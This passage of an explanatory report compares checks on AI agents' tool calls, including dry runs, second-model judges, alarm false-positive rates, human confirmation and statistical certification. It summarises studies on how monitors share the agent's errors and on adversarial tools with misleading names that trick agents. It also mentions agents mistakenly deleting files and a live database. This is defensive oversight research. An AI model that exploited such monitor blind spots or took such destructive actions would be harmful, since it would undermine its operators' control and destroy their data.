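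The software then needs a rule to compare the facts with, such as one that forbids a task in staging from deleting anything production uses. Someone has to write that rule, but the check doesn't depend on the model identifying the problem.

### Dry runs

A dry run shows what an action would change without making the change. The software can run the action on a copy of the data or use the command's preview mode, if there is one. *Prefix Executability* (2026) evaluates agents in a similar way, by finding the selected tool, checking the arguments and preconditions, and then running the action in a copied or isolated state. The method scores agents on benchmarks, but the same steps would work as a check on live actions.

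A preview that listed every file by its real location would probably have helped the developer whose agent followed links out of a test folder and deleted the original files. It would have shown tens of thousands of files outside the test folder. The preview would have had to follow links as the script did, because a list that skipped them would have looked harmless.

Software cannot preview some actions realistically. It can draft an email without sending it, but it cannot show how the recipient will react. Live data may also change between the preview and the action.

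The command can also change after the model writes it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes cases in which software between the model and the program altered the call. In one case, `console.log("test")` arrived without its quotation marks. In another, the receiving program replaced the literal text `%PATH%` with a stored value. A check should therefore examine the exact command that will run.

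### A second model as judge

Unlike rules and lookups, which cover only what someone has specified, a second language model can read the whole conversation and object for reasons nobody anticipated. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured whether such reviews help. In simulated customer service for an online shop, their software sent each proposed tool call, with a probability of one half, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Because the software chose calls at random, the researchers could estimate how reviewing one kind of call affected the final outcome.

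With OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano as the agent, reviews helped with both lookups and changes to records. The benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but uncertain for payment changes. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, although it helped with lookups of account details.

In a second test, on a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to one date-conversion tool raised the score by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). The researchers compared 49 groups of calls in this test without correcting for the number of comparisons, so single results like this one need confirmation. The reviewer could also replace a call with its own, so part of the gain may come from a newer model making some of the calls.

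#### Why the judge may make the same mistake

A judge that reads the same tool list as the agent may be misled by the same names. If `archive_files` suggests safe storage to one model, it probably does to another, since both learned from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. A different type of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of judge and found that the two were often wrong about the same items.

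None of these three studies tested tool names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) comes closer, reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed disguised program code. The paper also describes earlier tests on older code models, in which misleading variable names did more damage than random strings. That comparison is needed to separate the harm done by a misleading name from the loss of a useful one, although those models analysed code and did not choose actions.

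A judge's overall success rate may therefore overstate how often it catches choices that the agent made because of a name. Giving the judge the descriptions with neutral labels instead of names might help, but this is untested. It would take one extra model call instead of ten, but a misleading description could still mislead the judge in the same way as the agent.

The judge can also work alongside fixed rules. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which checks selected actions with a program that examines the current state and a model that assesses the conversation. All nine agents improved on a measure of success over three runs on a function-calling benchmark. The gains were smaller on airline customer service tasks and varied between agents.

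### How many alarms are right

A check can catch most faulty actions even though most of its alarms are false. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are faulty, and a check catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 actions, it flags 16 of the 20 faulty ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so 98 of its 114 alarms are false.

share of alarms that are right = 16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

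About six out of seven alarms are false, and the check still misses four faulty actions. For half the alarms to be correct, the check could wrongly flag no more than about 1.6% of sound actions.

In the test set that Shan and colleagues used, 56% of the actions were faulty, compared with 7.9% of the calls in their preliminary study. The last column below uses the same calculation to recalculate the share of correct alarms at that lower rate. The three language models, acting as judges, saw a summary of the project, while StateMirror could inspect the project's files.

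| Check | Faulty actions caught | Sound actions flagged | Alarms right in the test set | Alarms right if 7.9% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 72% | 6% | 94% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 45% | 17% | 77% | 19% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 53% | 30% | 69% | 13% |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 54% | 39% | 64% | 11% |

These recalculated figures may be too pessimistic. The researchers collected the test actions by looking for signs of failure, so even the sound ones were unusual. Ordinary actions might cause fewer false alarms.

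The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. If each of 114 alarms triggers a lookup that takes milliseconds, the 98 false ones cause almost no delay. But if each alarm interrupts a person, that person will soon expect alarms to be false and may also approve the actions that set off the 16 real ones.

### Asking a person before an irreversible action

Human confirmation is therefore best kept for actions that nobody can undo, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. A mistaken search doesn't need it, because the agent can correct the search after seeing an error message. Suresh Babu and Shukla similarly recommend requiring stronger evidence of the user's goal before an agent sends, deletes or shares something.

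A question asking a person to approve an action has to include the facts that the agent may have missed. "Delete the staging volume?" only repeats the label, which the person may trust for the same reason the agent did. "Permanently delete volume `3d2c42fb`, which holds the live customer database?" lets the person see the mistake. The software should get these facts from a lookup or dry run, since a description written by the agent could repeat its mistake.

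Approval should apply only to the exact action shown, so the software should ask again if the agent changes the target afterwards. A delay before deletion, like the 48 hours that Railway now applies, gives people time to cancel a deletion they approved too quickly.

### Certifying how often an agent chooses well

Developers also need to know how often an agent will choose badly before they let it use tools from strangers. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) describes LLMCert-T, a method that puts a statistical bound on that rate. The method evaluates the whole system that searches for and picks tools, rather than approving or rejecting single actions.

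Each trial starts with a request and about 300 tools. The agent sees the ten that best match the request, and another model then adds five more. The names of these five may include markers such as "v2" or "[official]", or characters that look like ordinary letters. After the agent chooses, the other model replaces its five tools, taking the agent's last choice into account. A trial succeeds only if the agent makes a satisfactory choice in every round.

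The researchers used 1,000 trials to calculate an upper bound on the true success rate, with 95% confidence. For example, about 180 successes give a bound of 0.20. The bound for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.81 with no tools added.

| What the added tools do | Bound after one round | Bound after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Look authoritative but don't do the job | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Crowd out the right tool with near-copies | 0.55 | 0.20 |
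| Request more access than the user has | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Contain warnings that prompt a refusal | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Do a related but different task | – | 0.75 |

The one-round figures are the fairer comparison with 0.81, because a ten-round trial fails after a single bad choice. If the rounds were independent, an agent that chose well 85% of the time would get through all ten in about 20% of trials. Even in one-round trials, the fall from 0.81 to 0.50 is large.

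Part of the loss came from the search, which often failed to show a suitable tool. When the researchers always included one in the list, the ten-round bound for authoritative-looking tools rose from 0.20 to 0.43. The best of five defences raised it only to 0.30. The four models in the main tests were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and are now old.

The guarantee holds only if the trials are independent, the added tools resemble those the agent will meet, and the program that judges each choice is right. In an audit of 200 outcomes, the program's judgments matched people's 93% of the time. An upper bound can show only that a system is unreliable, so a developer would need a lower bound to show that one is reliable. An agent that passed all 1,000 trials would have a 95% lower confidence bound of about 99.7% on its success rate, but only for tools like those in the trials.

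### Comparing the checks

None of these checks needs access to a model's activations, unlike the conflict probe that Qi and colleagues trained. But they don't replace the tests that change or remove the goal, which show whether an action depends on the task.

| Check | Access needed | Cost | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming and asking again | Text input and output, and a full list of names | About ten extra decisions per action | Choices that depend strongly on a name | Misread requests, misleading descriptions |
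| Plan validator | Rules for every tool, the current state and a formal goal | Little computing, much work to write the rules | Impossible steps, plans that miss the goal | Harm that the rules or goal leave out |
| Showing only the next tool | The same, and control of the tool list | Fewer tokens, sometimes an extra question | Premature or irrelevant tool calls | Wrong goals, wrong contracts |
| Looking up names | Read access to the live system | Milliseconds in StateMirror | Missing files and modules, and wrong targets if a rule covers them | Real targets that break no rule |
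| Dry run | A faithful copy or preview mode | From seconds to a full copy of the data | Unexpectedly large or misplaced changes | Effects outside the copy, later changes to the data |
| Second model as judge | The conversation and the proposed action | At least one model call, often 15 seconds or more | Some errors that nobody wrote a rule for | Errors that both models make |
| Human confirmation | A person who can see the verified facts | Delay and attention | Actions the person recognises as unwanted | Errors hidden by a misleading summary or approved out of habit |
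| Statistical certification | Text input and output, and a realistic supply of test tools | Thousands of decisions before release | Systems that often choose badly | Any particular bad action, unfamiliar kinds of tools |
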